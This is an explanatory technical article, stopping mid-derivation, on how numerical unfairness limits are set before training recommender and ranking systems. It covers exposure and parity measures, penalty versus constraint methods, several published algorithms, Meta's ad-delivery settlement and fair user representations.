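# Setting Unfairness Limits Before Training in Recommendation and Ranking

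## What it means to set an unfairness limit before training

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like each item in a catalogue and shows the user the items with the highest predictions. Shops, streaming services, job boards and news sites use these systems, and search engines do something similar when they rank results for a query. The systems learn from records of past behaviour and can reproduce the imbalances in those records. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built training methods that let a stakeholder (the operator, a regulator, or a group of sellers or users) set an unfairness limit, ε (epsilon), before training. The limit is a number that caps how unequal the results may be, and training searches for the most accurate model whose measured unfairness is at most ε.

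### From scores to a list

Most recommenders begin with scores. In matrix factorisation, the basic model that Huang and Yao (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, work with, every user and every item has a short list of numbers, a vector. The predicted rating of item j by user i is the product of the two vectors plus a correction for each side:

$$y_{ij} = p_i \cdot q_j + u_i + v_j$$

The term u accounts for users who rate everything high, and v accounts for items that everybody likes. If a user's vector is (1.0, 0.2) and a film's is (0.8, 0.5), their dot product is 0.9. Nobody decides what the entries stand for. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predictions are close to the recorded ratings. The user's vector is the user's representation, and the model uses it in everything it later computes for that user.

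Many services have clicks or purchases but no ratings, so they train on pairs of items. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses the standard loss for these pairs, −ln σ(score of clicked item − score of unclicked item), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the clicked item leads by two points, the loss is 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the total loss pushes clicked items above unclicked ones. The system then sorts each user's scores and shows the top of the list, often the top ten.

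This procedure doesn't use gender, race or seller size, but all three can affect the result. Huang and Yao use course recommendation as their running example. Women received 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so men supply most of the ratings for computing courses, and a model trained on those ratings may underestimate women's interest. Women then see fewer of these courses and rate fewer of them, so the next model has even fewer of their ratings to learn from.

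A recommender system can be unfair to the users who receive its lists or to those who want to appear in them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, give the examples of a job site that disproportionately shows low-paid work to one group, and a small seller whose goods are as good as a popular rival's but who gets far less exposure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) calls these concerns user fairness and item (or provider) fairness, and adds a joint version for systems that need to be fair to both.

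### What the number measures

A limit needs a measured quantity to act on. For users the simplest is the demographic parity difference, the absolute gap between two groups' average outcomes:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{group } 1] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{group } 0]\,\right|$$

If the average predicted rating is 3.9 for men and 3.6 for women, the difference is 0.3. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) treats this as one case of a general formula, |f(G₀) − f(G₁)|, where G₀ and G₁ are groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender, and f may be average rating, recommendation accuracy or, for groups of items, exposure.

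Huang and Yao argue against parity as a goal because it suits only cases where preferences are unrelated to the attribute. Tastes in films or courses often are related to it, they argue, so equal averages may mean worse recommendations. They prefer to compare errors, for instance whether the model overestimates one group's ratings while it underestimates the other's. A stakeholder can set a limit on either kind of measure, but the method doesn't determine which one is right.

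Two groups can also have the same average score but receive different lists. Suppose a recommender scores film X at 0.9 and film Y at 0.1 for every woman, and the reverse for every man. Both groups average 0.5, so the parity difference is zero, but every woman sees X first and every man sees Y first. *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (2021) makes the related point that similar score distributions across groups do not necessarily produce fair rankings.

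DP@10 is calculated from the recommendation lists themselves. Each group has a vector that records, for every item, the share of women or men whose top ten contains it. DP@10 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two vectors, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Strictly, each vector must first be divided by ten, because ten slots per user make its shares sum to ten. A lower value means the items are distributed more equally, and zero means the two groups receive each item equally often. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) gives the full formula.

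The scale is hard to read, though. If each list has one slot, the catalogue has two films, and film X goes to 70% of women and 30% of men, the divergence is only 0.08 with natural logarithms, while complete separation of the groups gives 0.69. A stakeholder who set ε = 0.1 to allow a ten-point gap would actually allow a forty-point one. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Jain index, a fairness score for items. The index is 0.6 when 60% of the catalogue appears equally often and the rest never appears, but it drops to 0.476 in an example where the same 60% appears unequally, so it can't be read as the percentage of the catalogue shown.

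For items, the usual quantity is exposure, the expected attention an item gets from its position. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) defines it by the fraction of users who look at each position, and its examples use a conventional weight that falls with the logarithm of the rank. With base 2, the weight is 1/log₂(1 + rank), so the first four positions get 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its items.

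Take four items, two from group A and two from group B:

| Order | Average exposure of A | Average exposure of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| ABAB | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| ABBA | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Swapping the letters gives the other three possible orders. A limit of ε = 0.20 rules out AABB, ABAB and their swapped versions, leaving only ABBA and BAAB. No fixed order has unfairness below 0.15, so a stricter limit would require drawing the order at random, as Singh and Joachims' method does.

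### A price or a maximum

There are two ways to bring a measure like this into training, and on paper they look almost alike:

- minimise loss + w × unfairness
- minimise loss subject to unfairness ≤ ε

The number w is a penalty weight. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) describes the first form for the gap in average ratings, with a weight to control the penalty's strength. Huang and Yao also used this form and gave the loss and the unfairness term equal weight.

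The four items show why a stakeholder can interpret ε but not w. Suppose the model scores the A items 0.9 and 0.8 and the B items 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying each score by the exposure of its position and adding the results gives 2.013 for AABB, 2.000 for ABAB and 1.986 for ABBA. The loss is the shortfall from 2.013. A weight below 0.1 then produces AABB, a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 produces ABAB, and a weight above 0.2 produces ABBA. Setting w = 0.15 therefore gives a gap of 0.22, but a regulator told only the weight can't know that. If the operator scores items out of ten instead of out of one, the thresholds move to 1 and 2, and the same weight produces AABB and a gap of 0.35. The limit ε = 0.20 selects ABBA on both scales, reducing the total by about 1.3%.

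Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this case for deep learning in general in *Position*. They argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, because it only sets one term against others that may have different units. Its effect is often nonlinear and seldom carries over to another model or task, and finding a usable value can take many full training runs. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a search over weights needed seven runs to meet that requirement without overshooting badly. They also argue that limits help with accountability, because someone who raises ε visibly relaxes the requirement, while someone who relaxes it by lowering w can describe the change as routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be more suitable when fairness is one preference among several and no particular level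 is mandatory.

The link between the two forms is a multiplier, λ. It takes the place of w, but training adjusts it:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{loss} + \lambda\,(\text{unfairness} - \varepsilon), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{unfairness} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while unfairness exceeds ε, which gives the fairness term more weight, and falls when unfairness is below ε, which gives accuracy more weight. In the four-item example, again with scores out of one, suppose ε is 0.20 and η is 1. At λ = 0 the best order is AABB, which exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ becomes 0.15. The best order is then ABAB, which still exceeds the limit by 0.02, so λ rises to 0.17, 0.19 and then 0.21, where ABBA becomes the best order and meets the limit. Because ABBA's unfairness is below ε, λ then falls again. In practice, too,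 multipliers do not always settle on one value.

When λ is fixed, ε does not affect which candidate wins, because λ × ε is then a constant subtracted from every candidate's total. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) used this observation in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* to reinterpret several earlier methods as approximate solutions to a constrained problem with the multipliers fixed at hand-picked values. A user of those methods who wanted a particular limit had to search for multiplier values that met it.

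In convex problems, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, the right fixed penalty weight can do as well as a limit. That weight is the final value of λ, but finding it generally requires solving the constrained problem. Neural networks are not convex, and for them the right weight may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε somewhere between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε, but no fixed penalty weight on sin x reaches it. Any weight below 1 sends x to π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 sends x to 0, where sin x is well within the limit but the objective is at its worst.

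### A difference or a ratio

OmniFair (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) is a system for training fair classifiers. Before training, the user declares how to divide people into groups, which metric to compare, and the largest disparity ε to allow. Even a stated limit can be misunderstood, because "disparity" can mean either the difference between two groups' values or their ratio.

Suppose a system selects 10% of one group and 8% of another. The gap is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.8. In a second system the rates are 50% and 40%: the ratio is again 0.8, but the gap is 0.10. A limit of 0.05 on the difference passes the first system and fails the second, while a limit on the ratio cannot tell them apart. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derive the formula that connects the two. If the relative shortfall is one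 minus the smaller value over the larger, then

$$\text{relative shortfall} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger value}}$$

For values between 0 and 1, the shortfall is therefore never smaller than the difference. A cap of 0.2 on the shortfall guarantees a difference of at most 0.2, but a cap of 0.2 on the difference doesn't guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.2. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but the error is twice as common for Black defendants. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to use the difference. With rates this low, though, a handful of cases can change the ratio a lot. When they asked five teams that had trained models with one of these measures, all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers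 had, not because of this instability.

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) defines equal exposure as a ratio of exactly 1, and Singh and Joachims define it as an equality between two averages. These requirements are equivalent when no deviation is allowed, but they differ once a stakeholder allows some. In the four-item example, B's shortfall relative to A is 43% under AABB, 29% under ABAB and 21% under ABBA. A limit of 0.20 on the difference allows ABBA, but a limit of 0.20 on the shortfall rules out every fixed order. The difference also depends on the units. Singh and Joachims don't specify the base of their logarithm, and natural logarithms would multiply every exposure by 1.44, raising ABBA's gap to 0.22, above the limit, without changing the ratio.

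The same ambiguity seems to affect the paper's illustration. It ranks three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 above three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, and reports that the women get 30% less exposure. Under the paper's stated weighting, they get 45% less. The 30% is probably the absolute gap in average exposure, which is 0.32 using base-2 logarithms.

### Where the limit belongs

Researchers disagree about where in the system to apply the limit ε. Singh and Joachims constrain the ranking. Song and colleagues limit how much the user representation reveals about the sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model that meets ε on the data used to build it may still exceed it on new data, so others test whether the model meets the limit on held-out data. Chen and colleagues set no limit before training and let the operator choose how strict to be afterwards. These approaches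 differ over whether the mathematical bounds apply to the kind of fairness people care about, whether training produces a model that meets the limit, and whether any guarantee still holds after someone changes the limit.

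## Limits placed on the ranking itself

The main reason for placing the unfairness limit on the ranking is that scores affect sellers and applicants only through their position in the list. A seller needs buyers to see an offer to earn money from it, and an applicant needs an employer to read the application to get an interview. Both depend on that position.

Sorting discards the size of the difference between two scores, which strengthens the case for limits on the ranking itself. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) give a more extreme version of their job-applicant example, with five men at a relevance of 0.89 and five women at 0.88. With the same logarithmic weights as before, sorting gives the women 46% less exposure than the men, although their relevance is only 0.01 lower. A limit of 0.05 on the gap in average scores would allow this ranking.

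The small difference may not reflect merit either. In their 2018 paper, Singh and Joachims point out that a lead of 0.03 could arise because 3% of employers are biased. They also explain that better predictions won't solve the problem, because sorting by probability of relevance is the best order for the searcher under many common quality measures. That sorting produces the exposure gap, so a designer who wants a smaller gap has to require it separately.

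A limit on the ranking also has the practical advantage that an outsider who knows the groups can check it by counting positions in the lists, without access to the model.

### A linear programme over random rankings

Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, so checking each one is hopeless for lists of any length. Singh and Joachims' 2018 method works instead with a table P, in which the entry P_ij is the probability that item i appears at position j. If u_i is the item's relevance and v_j the exposure weight of the position, the problem is

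$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} u_i P_{ij} v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where every row and every column of P sums to 1 and no entry is negative. The two sums inside the bars are the average exposures of groups A and B. Everything here is linear in P (the absolute value splits into two linear inequalities), so a standard solver finds the exact optimum. The original constraint requires equal exposure, ε = 0, and allowing a gap leaves the problem just as easy.

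The system must convert the table of probabilities into rankings it can show to users. A classical theorem, due to Birkhoff and von Neumann, says that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) gives an upper bound of n² − n + 1 rankings for n items, which is 13 for four items and 91 for ten. Each time someone makes the query, the system draws one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities.

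In the four-item example no fixed order has a gap of exactly 0.20. A random policy can reach it:

| Policy | Exposure gap | Relevance × exposure |
|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0.350 | 2.013 |
| ABAB | 0.219 | 2.000 |
| ABAB 72% of the time, ABBA 28% | 0.200 | 1.996 |
| ABBA | 0.150 | 1.986 |
| ABBA and BAAB, half each | 0 | 1.956 |

The mixture just meets the limit and reduces the total by 0.8%, compared with 1.3% for ABBA alone. If the stakeholder later tightened ε to 0.18, the operator would only have to change the split to about 43 and 57. Complete equality, which no fixed order achieves, would reduce the total by only 2.8%.

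No penalty weight makes this mixture the only best policy. Between gaps of 0.219 and 0, reducing the gap lowers the total by 0.2 times the reduction, so a weight just below 0.2 leaves the policy at ABAB and any weight above 0.2 moves it to equal exposure. At exactly 0.2, every point in between is tied.

The programme guarantees the limit only on average. On 72% of page views the user sees the ranking ABAB, which has a gap of 0.219. This hardly matters for a shop with thousands of visitors a day, since exposure adds up across page views. But when one recruiter searches once to fill a job opening, the applicants get a single randomly drawn ranking, and the limit holds only as an average over the rankings that could have been drawn.

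Singh and Joachims' framework can also make exposure proportional to merit instead of equal, by dividing each group's exposure by its average relevance before comparing the groups. Average relevance is 0.85 for the A items and 0.65 for the B items. The quotients for A and B are 0.88 and 0.82 under ABAB, and 0.84 and 0.87 under ABBA, so ABBA slightly favours group B by this standard. A stakeholder who thinks exposure should follow merit would have to accept a larger raw exposure gap than one who wants equal exposure.

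The choice between equal-exposure and merit-based limits matters because the relevance scores can be wrong. As Li and colleagues note, the method takes these scores from a base ranker as given and only allocates exposure. If the base ranker underrates one group, an equal-exposure limit still gives that group the required exposure, though the system may pick the wrong items within it. A merit-based limit is calculated from the same flawed scores, so the solver can meet it exactly and still give the group too little exposure.

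The programme can also rank only the candidates it receives, and it is slow. Ge, Liu and colleagues adapted it to film recommendation in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), with the most-shown 20% of films as one group and the rest as the other. Each user's table has as many rows and columns as there are candidates, so they reranked only the 200 films that a base recommender scored highest. On MovieLens-100K, which has 100,000 film ratings, this took 90 minutes on one processor core for all 943 users. With 800 candidates, it took 60.5 hours.

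Reranking only 200 candidates largely kept the method from promoting unpopular films. Popular films made up 99.96% of the top-ten lists from matrix factorisation before reranking and 91.9% after. With a neural base recommender, the share stayed at 100%, presumably because the candidates included almost no unpopular films, and a limit on the final ranking can't help items that an earlier stage has removed.

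### Training the policy instead of correcting it

Singh and Joachims' 2019 method, Fair-PG-Rank, deals with the fixed relevances by training the model and the ranking policy together. The model gives each item a score. The policy, called a Plackett–Luce policy, draws the first item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then draws the second from those left in the same way, and so on. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best item comes first 29% of the time, but with scores ten times as large, it comes first 64% of the time. Training can therefore spread or concentrate exposure by changing the scores. It samples rankings, measures their usefulness and unfairness, and makes the better ones more probable.

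The unfairness measure is one-sided. For two groups, with A the group of higher merit, it is

$$D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{exposure of } A}{\text{merit of } A} - \frac{\text{exposure of } B}{\text{merit of } B}\right)$$

Exposure often cannot be exactly proportional to merit. If one document is highly relevant and the others are nearly worthless, the others must still go somewhere in the ranking, and any position gives them more exposure than they merit. The measure therefore counts only excess exposure for the more deserving side, and ABBA scores zero on it.

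Fair-PG-Rank is formulated to maximise usefulness while keeping average unfairness at or below a limit δ. In practice, Singh and Joachims fix the penalty weight λ, train, and compute the corresponding δ afterwards, so the method they present as constrained uses a penalty. Unlike the linear programme, it has access to the features. They report that training can identify and avoid biased features, which a method that only reorders finished scores cannot do.

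Much of the later work still uses the term "constraints" for what are in practice penalties. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, propose four "fairness constraints" for consumers and producers, then add them to the accuracy loss in a weighted sum. An algorithm adjusts the weights during training to find a model in which no objective can improve without making another worse. Many models meet this condition, including some very unequal ones, and stakeholders have no way to set a numerical limit on unfairness.

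Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, change what gets measured. With logarithmic weights, position 100 still carries 15% of the weight of position one, so a group could collect much of its exposure at ranks that nobody reads. Their measure counts only items in the first K positions:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A,\ i \in \text{top } K} e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B,\ i \in \text{top } K} e_i\right|$$

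An item's membership in the top K changes abruptly as scores change, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The method finds the score of the item just below the cutoff and replaces the abrupt change with a smooth function of the difference between each item's score and that score. On film data with groups such as documentaries and other films, and with K set to 50, 100 or 200, it was more accurate than earlier training methods at the same measured unfairness.

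This is also a penalty method, which adds the squared gap times a weight C to the training objective. The experiments vary C from zero to values as large as a billion. The paper proves that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is at that point.

This measure is also hard to read as a limit because it depends on scores and not directly on positions. The exposure e_i is the exponential of the item's score divided by the sum of the exponentials over all items. When the whole list is counted, the gap for AABB is 0.05 with scores of 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.38 with scores ten times as large, though a system that sorts by score shows the same list both times. Counting only the top two narrows the difference (0.27 and 0.44), but a model can still lower the gap by moving its scores closer together, without changing what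 users see.

*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) returns to exposure by position. Its method estimates every document's expected exposure from sampled rankings, in a form that standard training software can differentiate. A developer can then write any fairness loss in a few lines. The paper uses such losses as the whole training objective and sets no limit on them. One loss, based on squared differences in exposure per unit of relevance, ended near 28 on one search dataset and near 9.5 on another. Without a limit to compare these numbers with, a stakeholder could not tell whether either system was acceptable.

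The results also need care because Oosterhuis and colleagues found, while preparing the final version, that their gradient formula was wrong. It did not account for the possibility that a document falls outside the top K. They printed a corrected formula but had no time to repeat the experiments. On the fairness losses, the flawed version had ended up performing about as well as an older estimator. The method could still be useful for real limits, since a constraint on exposure needs this kind of differentiable estimate.

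### Limits on pairwise accuracy

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, drop positions altogether and look at pairs. For two groups, let

$$\text{Acc}_{A>B} = P(\text{score of } x > \text{score of } x' \mid x \in A,\ x' \in B,\ x \text{ is truly better})$$

and define Acc with B first in the same way. The limit is |Acc_A>B − Acc_B>A| ≤ ε. In words, a B item that deserves to beat an A item should do so about as often as in the reverse case. This is a true limit, which they enforce during training with multipliers.

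Suppose that only the first A item and the first B item in the four-item example are relevant. AABB ranks the relevant A item above the irrelevant B item, but it also ranks the irrelevant A item above the relevant B item. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 100% for A and 0% for B, the largest gap possible. Under ABAB, accuracy is 100% for both groups. The gap is zero, so ABAB satisfies any pairwise limit even though its exposure gap is 0.219.

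A pairwise limit directly addresses the complaint that one group is underrated. It never requires the system to promote a worse item, which makes it easier to defend to users. But it counts a mistake at the top of the list the same as a mistake between positions 99 and 100. Zhang, Hu and colleagues criticize pairwise measures in general because they often don't account for people looking mostly at the top. Applying the measure also requires knowing which item is truly better, and a system that learns from clicks may have the least evidence about the items it seldom shows.

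### Limits over many rounds

All these limits apply to groups whose membership stays fixed. Ge and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when items are grouped by popularity. For example, items A and B might be popular and C and D unpopular, with a parity rule that requires each list to contain one item from each group. If D attracts slightly more clicks than C, the system repeatedly gives D the slot for unpopular items. D becomes popular, but the rule still counts it as unpopular, so D keeps the slot and C is never shown.

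Their method, FCPO, treats recommendation as a sequence of decisions. In each round the system sees the user's recent history and recommends K items. The reward is the number of items that get positive feedback, and the cost is the number that belong to the popular group. The stakeholder caps the popular group's share of recommendations at α′, so the cost per round should be at most α′K. The formal limit d applies to the discounted total:

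$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \text{cost}_t\right] \le d, \qquad d = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha' K$$

where γ, below 1, makes later rounds count for less. With one item per round, γ = 0.9 and α′ = 0.4, a long run gives d = 4. Popular items in each of the first four rounds use up only 3.44 of it. The limit is therefore real, but it restrains the whole sequence and leaves any single round free.

Two extra networks predict future reward and future cost. Each training step computes the change that most increases reward while keeping predicted cost within d, then shrinks that change until the check succeeds. Ge and colleagues trained three versions with different caps and evaluated the lists on later data, with group labels held fixed. NDCG@10, given here in percent, is a standard accuracy score that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a ten-item list.

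| Cap on popular items | Share, MovieLens-100K | NDCG@10 | Share, MovieLens-1M | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.4% | 7.33 | 96.9% | 5.27 |
| 80% | 68.3% | 5.20 | 68.3% | 3.92 |
| 40% | 36.7% | 2.37 | 62.7% | 2.99 |

The limit in the first row has no effect, because no list can contain more than 100% popular films. The paper calls it a light constraint, but the good results come from the recommender, not from a fairness requirement. In the second row, the system stays well under its cap and loses more than a quarter of its accuracy, probably more than it needed to lose to keep the popular share at 80%. In the third row, the system meets the cap on the smaller dataset but loses two thirds of its accuracy. On the larger dataset, it exceeds the cap by 23 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's stated aim of a requirement that is always satisfied. Even the 40% cap is lenient,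 because popular films make up 20% of the catalogue and would have a 20% share if every film got equal exposure.

Ge and colleagues also ran 400 consecutive recommendations in which the model kept learning and films changed groups as their exposure changed. FCPO ended with a much lower popular share than the reranking method, which updated its groups only every 100 steps. FCPO also fluctuated more.

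Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, set limits for both sides of a marketplace at once. The operator first works out what each item would get under a plan designed purely to be fair to items, and what each type of user would get if always shown their best item. The system then maximises revenue subject to

$$\text{outcome of item } i \ge \delta_I \times \text{its fair outcome}, \qquad \text{outcome of user type } j \ge \delta_U \times \text{its best outcome}$$

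If a seller would earn 200 a day under the item-fair plan and δ_I is 0.8, the system must deliver at least 160. This floor is equivalent to a 20% cap on the seller's shortfall. The operator can't choose the floors for both sides freely, since the best plan for one side may be terrible for the other. Both floors can always be met if their fractions add up to 1 or less, because the system can follow each side's best plan for the matching share of the time.

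A new platform doesn't know who will buy what, so it can't check whether it is meeting the floors. The algorithm, FORM, estimates purchase probabilities as it goes. In each round it loosens the floors by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, solves the problem, and mixes in some random recommendations to keep learning about neglected items. The allowance shrinks as data accumulate, so the sellers and users of the early rounds bear the violations. The main theorem bounds the average violation over T rounds by a quantity proportional to T to the power −1/3, so eight times as many rounds halve the bound. Rounds that exceed the floors can't offset rounds that miss them in this average, which makes it stricter than FCPO's discounted total.

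In a simulation with Amazon review data (30 products, five user types, 2,000 visits), floors of 0.2 kept the revenue loss within 10%. Two earlier two-sided methods lost about 38%, though neither was built to protect revenue. Nearly every item reached its floor or came close. The product revenues were random numbers, so the percentages illustrate the method's behavior but don't estimate what a shop would lose.

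### Who pays for an exposure limit

Moving one item up a ranking moves another down, which changes what some users see. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), analyse when this makes users much less satisfied. If half the users love one item and half love another, giving everyone their favourite also treats the items well, so the limit doesn't reduce user satisfaction. If everyone prefers the same item, each percentage point of recommendations given to the other lowers user satisfaction by roughly a percentage point. They prove that for two user types with opposite tastes, the worst-off user loses less as the types approach equal size.

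New users are especially at risk from item limits. The system knows little about them, so it estimates their tastes as an average of everyone else's, which makes every preference look weak. The limits require the system to show unpopular items to somebody, and on these estimates new users seem to lose least. In the worst case, they receive the items that people like least overall, even when the system is trying to protect its worst-off user. Greenwood and colleagues looked for this effect in a prototype recommender for research preprints. Users with little data did get poor recommendations, but on average the item limits didn't make those recommendations worse.

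One response is to put the limit on accuracy and reduce unfairness as far as that permits. *Equity of Attention* (2018) did this for series of rankings, seeking attention in proportion to relevance while holding ranking quality above a bound. SoFA, a 2023 method from Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Fairly Recommending with Social Attributes*, brings the idea into training. It minimises two kinds of inequality between item groups, one in ordinary exposure and one that counts each viewer's followers or friends, subject to

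$$\text{training loss} \le \xi$$

Whenever the loss exceeds the limit ξ, the next step must reduce both the loss and the unfairness. The guarantee now protects the operator. A disadvantaged seller is not guaranteed any specific level of fairness and gets only as much as the limit on loss allows.

On data from the video service Kuaishou, the setting that gave most weight to ordinary exposure cut inequality in exposure from 0.097 to 0.005, while NDCG@5, the same accuracy score for the top five, fell only from 0.243 to 0.240. On Epinions, a product-review site, the corresponding setting cut NDCG@5 from 0.0443 to 0.0185, a loss of 58%. Of the four other settings in the same comparison, one lost nothing and three lost between 0.5% and 18%. The results tables don't give the final training loss, so they don't show whether training missed its limit or met it and the lists got worse anyway. The second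 is quite possible, because the loss is summed over all pairs of clicked and unclicked items, and a few changes at the top of each list can lower NDCG@5 sharply while barely changing the total.

### A limit imposed on Meta

Advertising provides the clearest case of an outside party imposing a numerical limit on a working system. In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it. The settlement required Meta to build a system that narrows the difference between the eligible audience and the actual one, and the department announced the targets in January 2023.

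The measure, called variance, compares the make-up of the eligible audience with that of the people shown the ad. If women are 50% of the first and 42% of the second, the variance for sex is 8%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for sex on 91.7% of housing ads, and for estimated race or ethnicity on 81.0% of them. The requirement combined a cap on variance with a minimum share of ads that had to meet it, so the remaining 8.3% and 19% of ads had no cap. Meta had to report its figures every four months, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, verified them.

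Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying real ads, as any advertiser could. They found that it reduced variance but also raised the cost of each person reached, so an ad reached fewer people for a given budget.

They trace part of the problem to the terms of the settlement. The targets count impressions, not people, so showing the same woman an ad five times counts as five. The targets also allow levelling down. Suppose an ad with an evenly split eligible audience gets 700 impressions among men and 420 among women, a variance of 12.5%. Removing 100 of the men's impressions lowers the variance to 8.8%, which is within the target, without showing the ad to any more women. The exposure limits in the methods above divide a fixed set of positions, so reducing one group's exposure increases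 another's. Ad delivery has no fixed total, so if only the difference is limited, the platform can reduce it either by showing the ad more to one group or by showing it less to the other.

The agreement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended that period, the targets no longer bind Meta.

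## Limits placed on what the user representation reveals

A limit on one ranking covers only that ranking. A shop that has computed a vector for each customer tends to reuse it, for instance to pick the items in an email or to order search results, and each use would need its own limit. The alternative is to limit what the vector reveals about the customer's sensitive attribute, such as gender. Any ranker whose only information about the customer is this vector, including one designed later, can treat women and men differently only to the extent that the vector distinguishes them.

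The argument rests on the data processing inequality from information theory, by which no calculation on a vector can add information about gender that the vector lacks. The inequality alone doesn't limit the gap in outcomes, but Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that limiting the vector's information about gender limits this gap, measured as the demographic parity difference. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes that their theorem bounds an increasing function of that difference, not the difference itself.

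In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Song and colleagues explain that fair training methods usually depend on the institution that makes the decisions, which may be indifferent or hostile to fairness. A data collector, community organisation or regulator could instead convert the data into representations that meet a limit and release only those. Deleting the gender or race column would not be enough, because a model can use postcodes and other correlated features in its place. According to *LEGO* (2025), user embeddings in recommenders can encode gender, race and age even when the training data do not state them, so retraining from scratch doesn't remove this information.

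Gupta and colleagues give another reason to prefer limits on information. An employer can achieve equal selection rates by choosing the best candidates from one group and random candidates from the other. If the representation contains almost no information about group membership, the employer can't apply two standards like this. The same limit also prevents an employer from favouring a group because of past discrimination, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge fairness sometimes requires.

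The protection also depends on the ranker having no other information about the user. In the matrix factorisation model described earlier, each user has a correction term as well as a vector, so the limit would have to cover both. It would not have to cover item vectors, because they are the same for every user.

### What a limit in nats allows

Mutual information is measured here in nats, a scale few stakeholders will have used. Suppose half the users are women, and the representation contains a single yes/no entry that matches the user's gender with some frequency:

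| Entry matches gender | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 72% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The last figure is the natural logarithm of 2, the most that anything can reveal about a two-valued attribute. Even a limit of 0.10 allows an observer to guess gender correctly 72% of the time. Song and colleagues describe their limits as interpretable by non-experts. These limits are easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but a stakeholder would still need a table like this one to choose a sensible value.

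### The objective of Song and colleagues

Let x be a person's record, u the sensitive attribute and z the representation. A neural network called the encoder reads x and u, and produces a probability distribution from which the system draws z. Two people with similar records can therefore receive the same z, which helps to hide who belongs to which group. Song and colleagues train the encoder to solve

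$$\max\ I(x; z \mid u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z; u) < \varepsilon$$

The first term measures how much information z carries about the record for someone who already knows the attribute u. Because the term is conditioned on u, it doesn't increase when z includes information that gender alone would supply. Otherwise, training would favor a z that repeats anything in the record, including features that mostly indicate gender.

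Both I(x; z | u) and I(z; u) are hard to compute because they require the distribution of z over the whole population. To estimate I(x; z | u), Song and colleagues train a decoder, a second network, to reconstruct x from z and u. The better the reconstruction, the higher the guaranteed minimum for I(x; z | u). To limit I(z; u), they derive two quantities that are never smaller than it.

The first, C₁, measures how far each person's distribution is from a fixed reference distribution p(z), called the prior. The derivation takes two steps:

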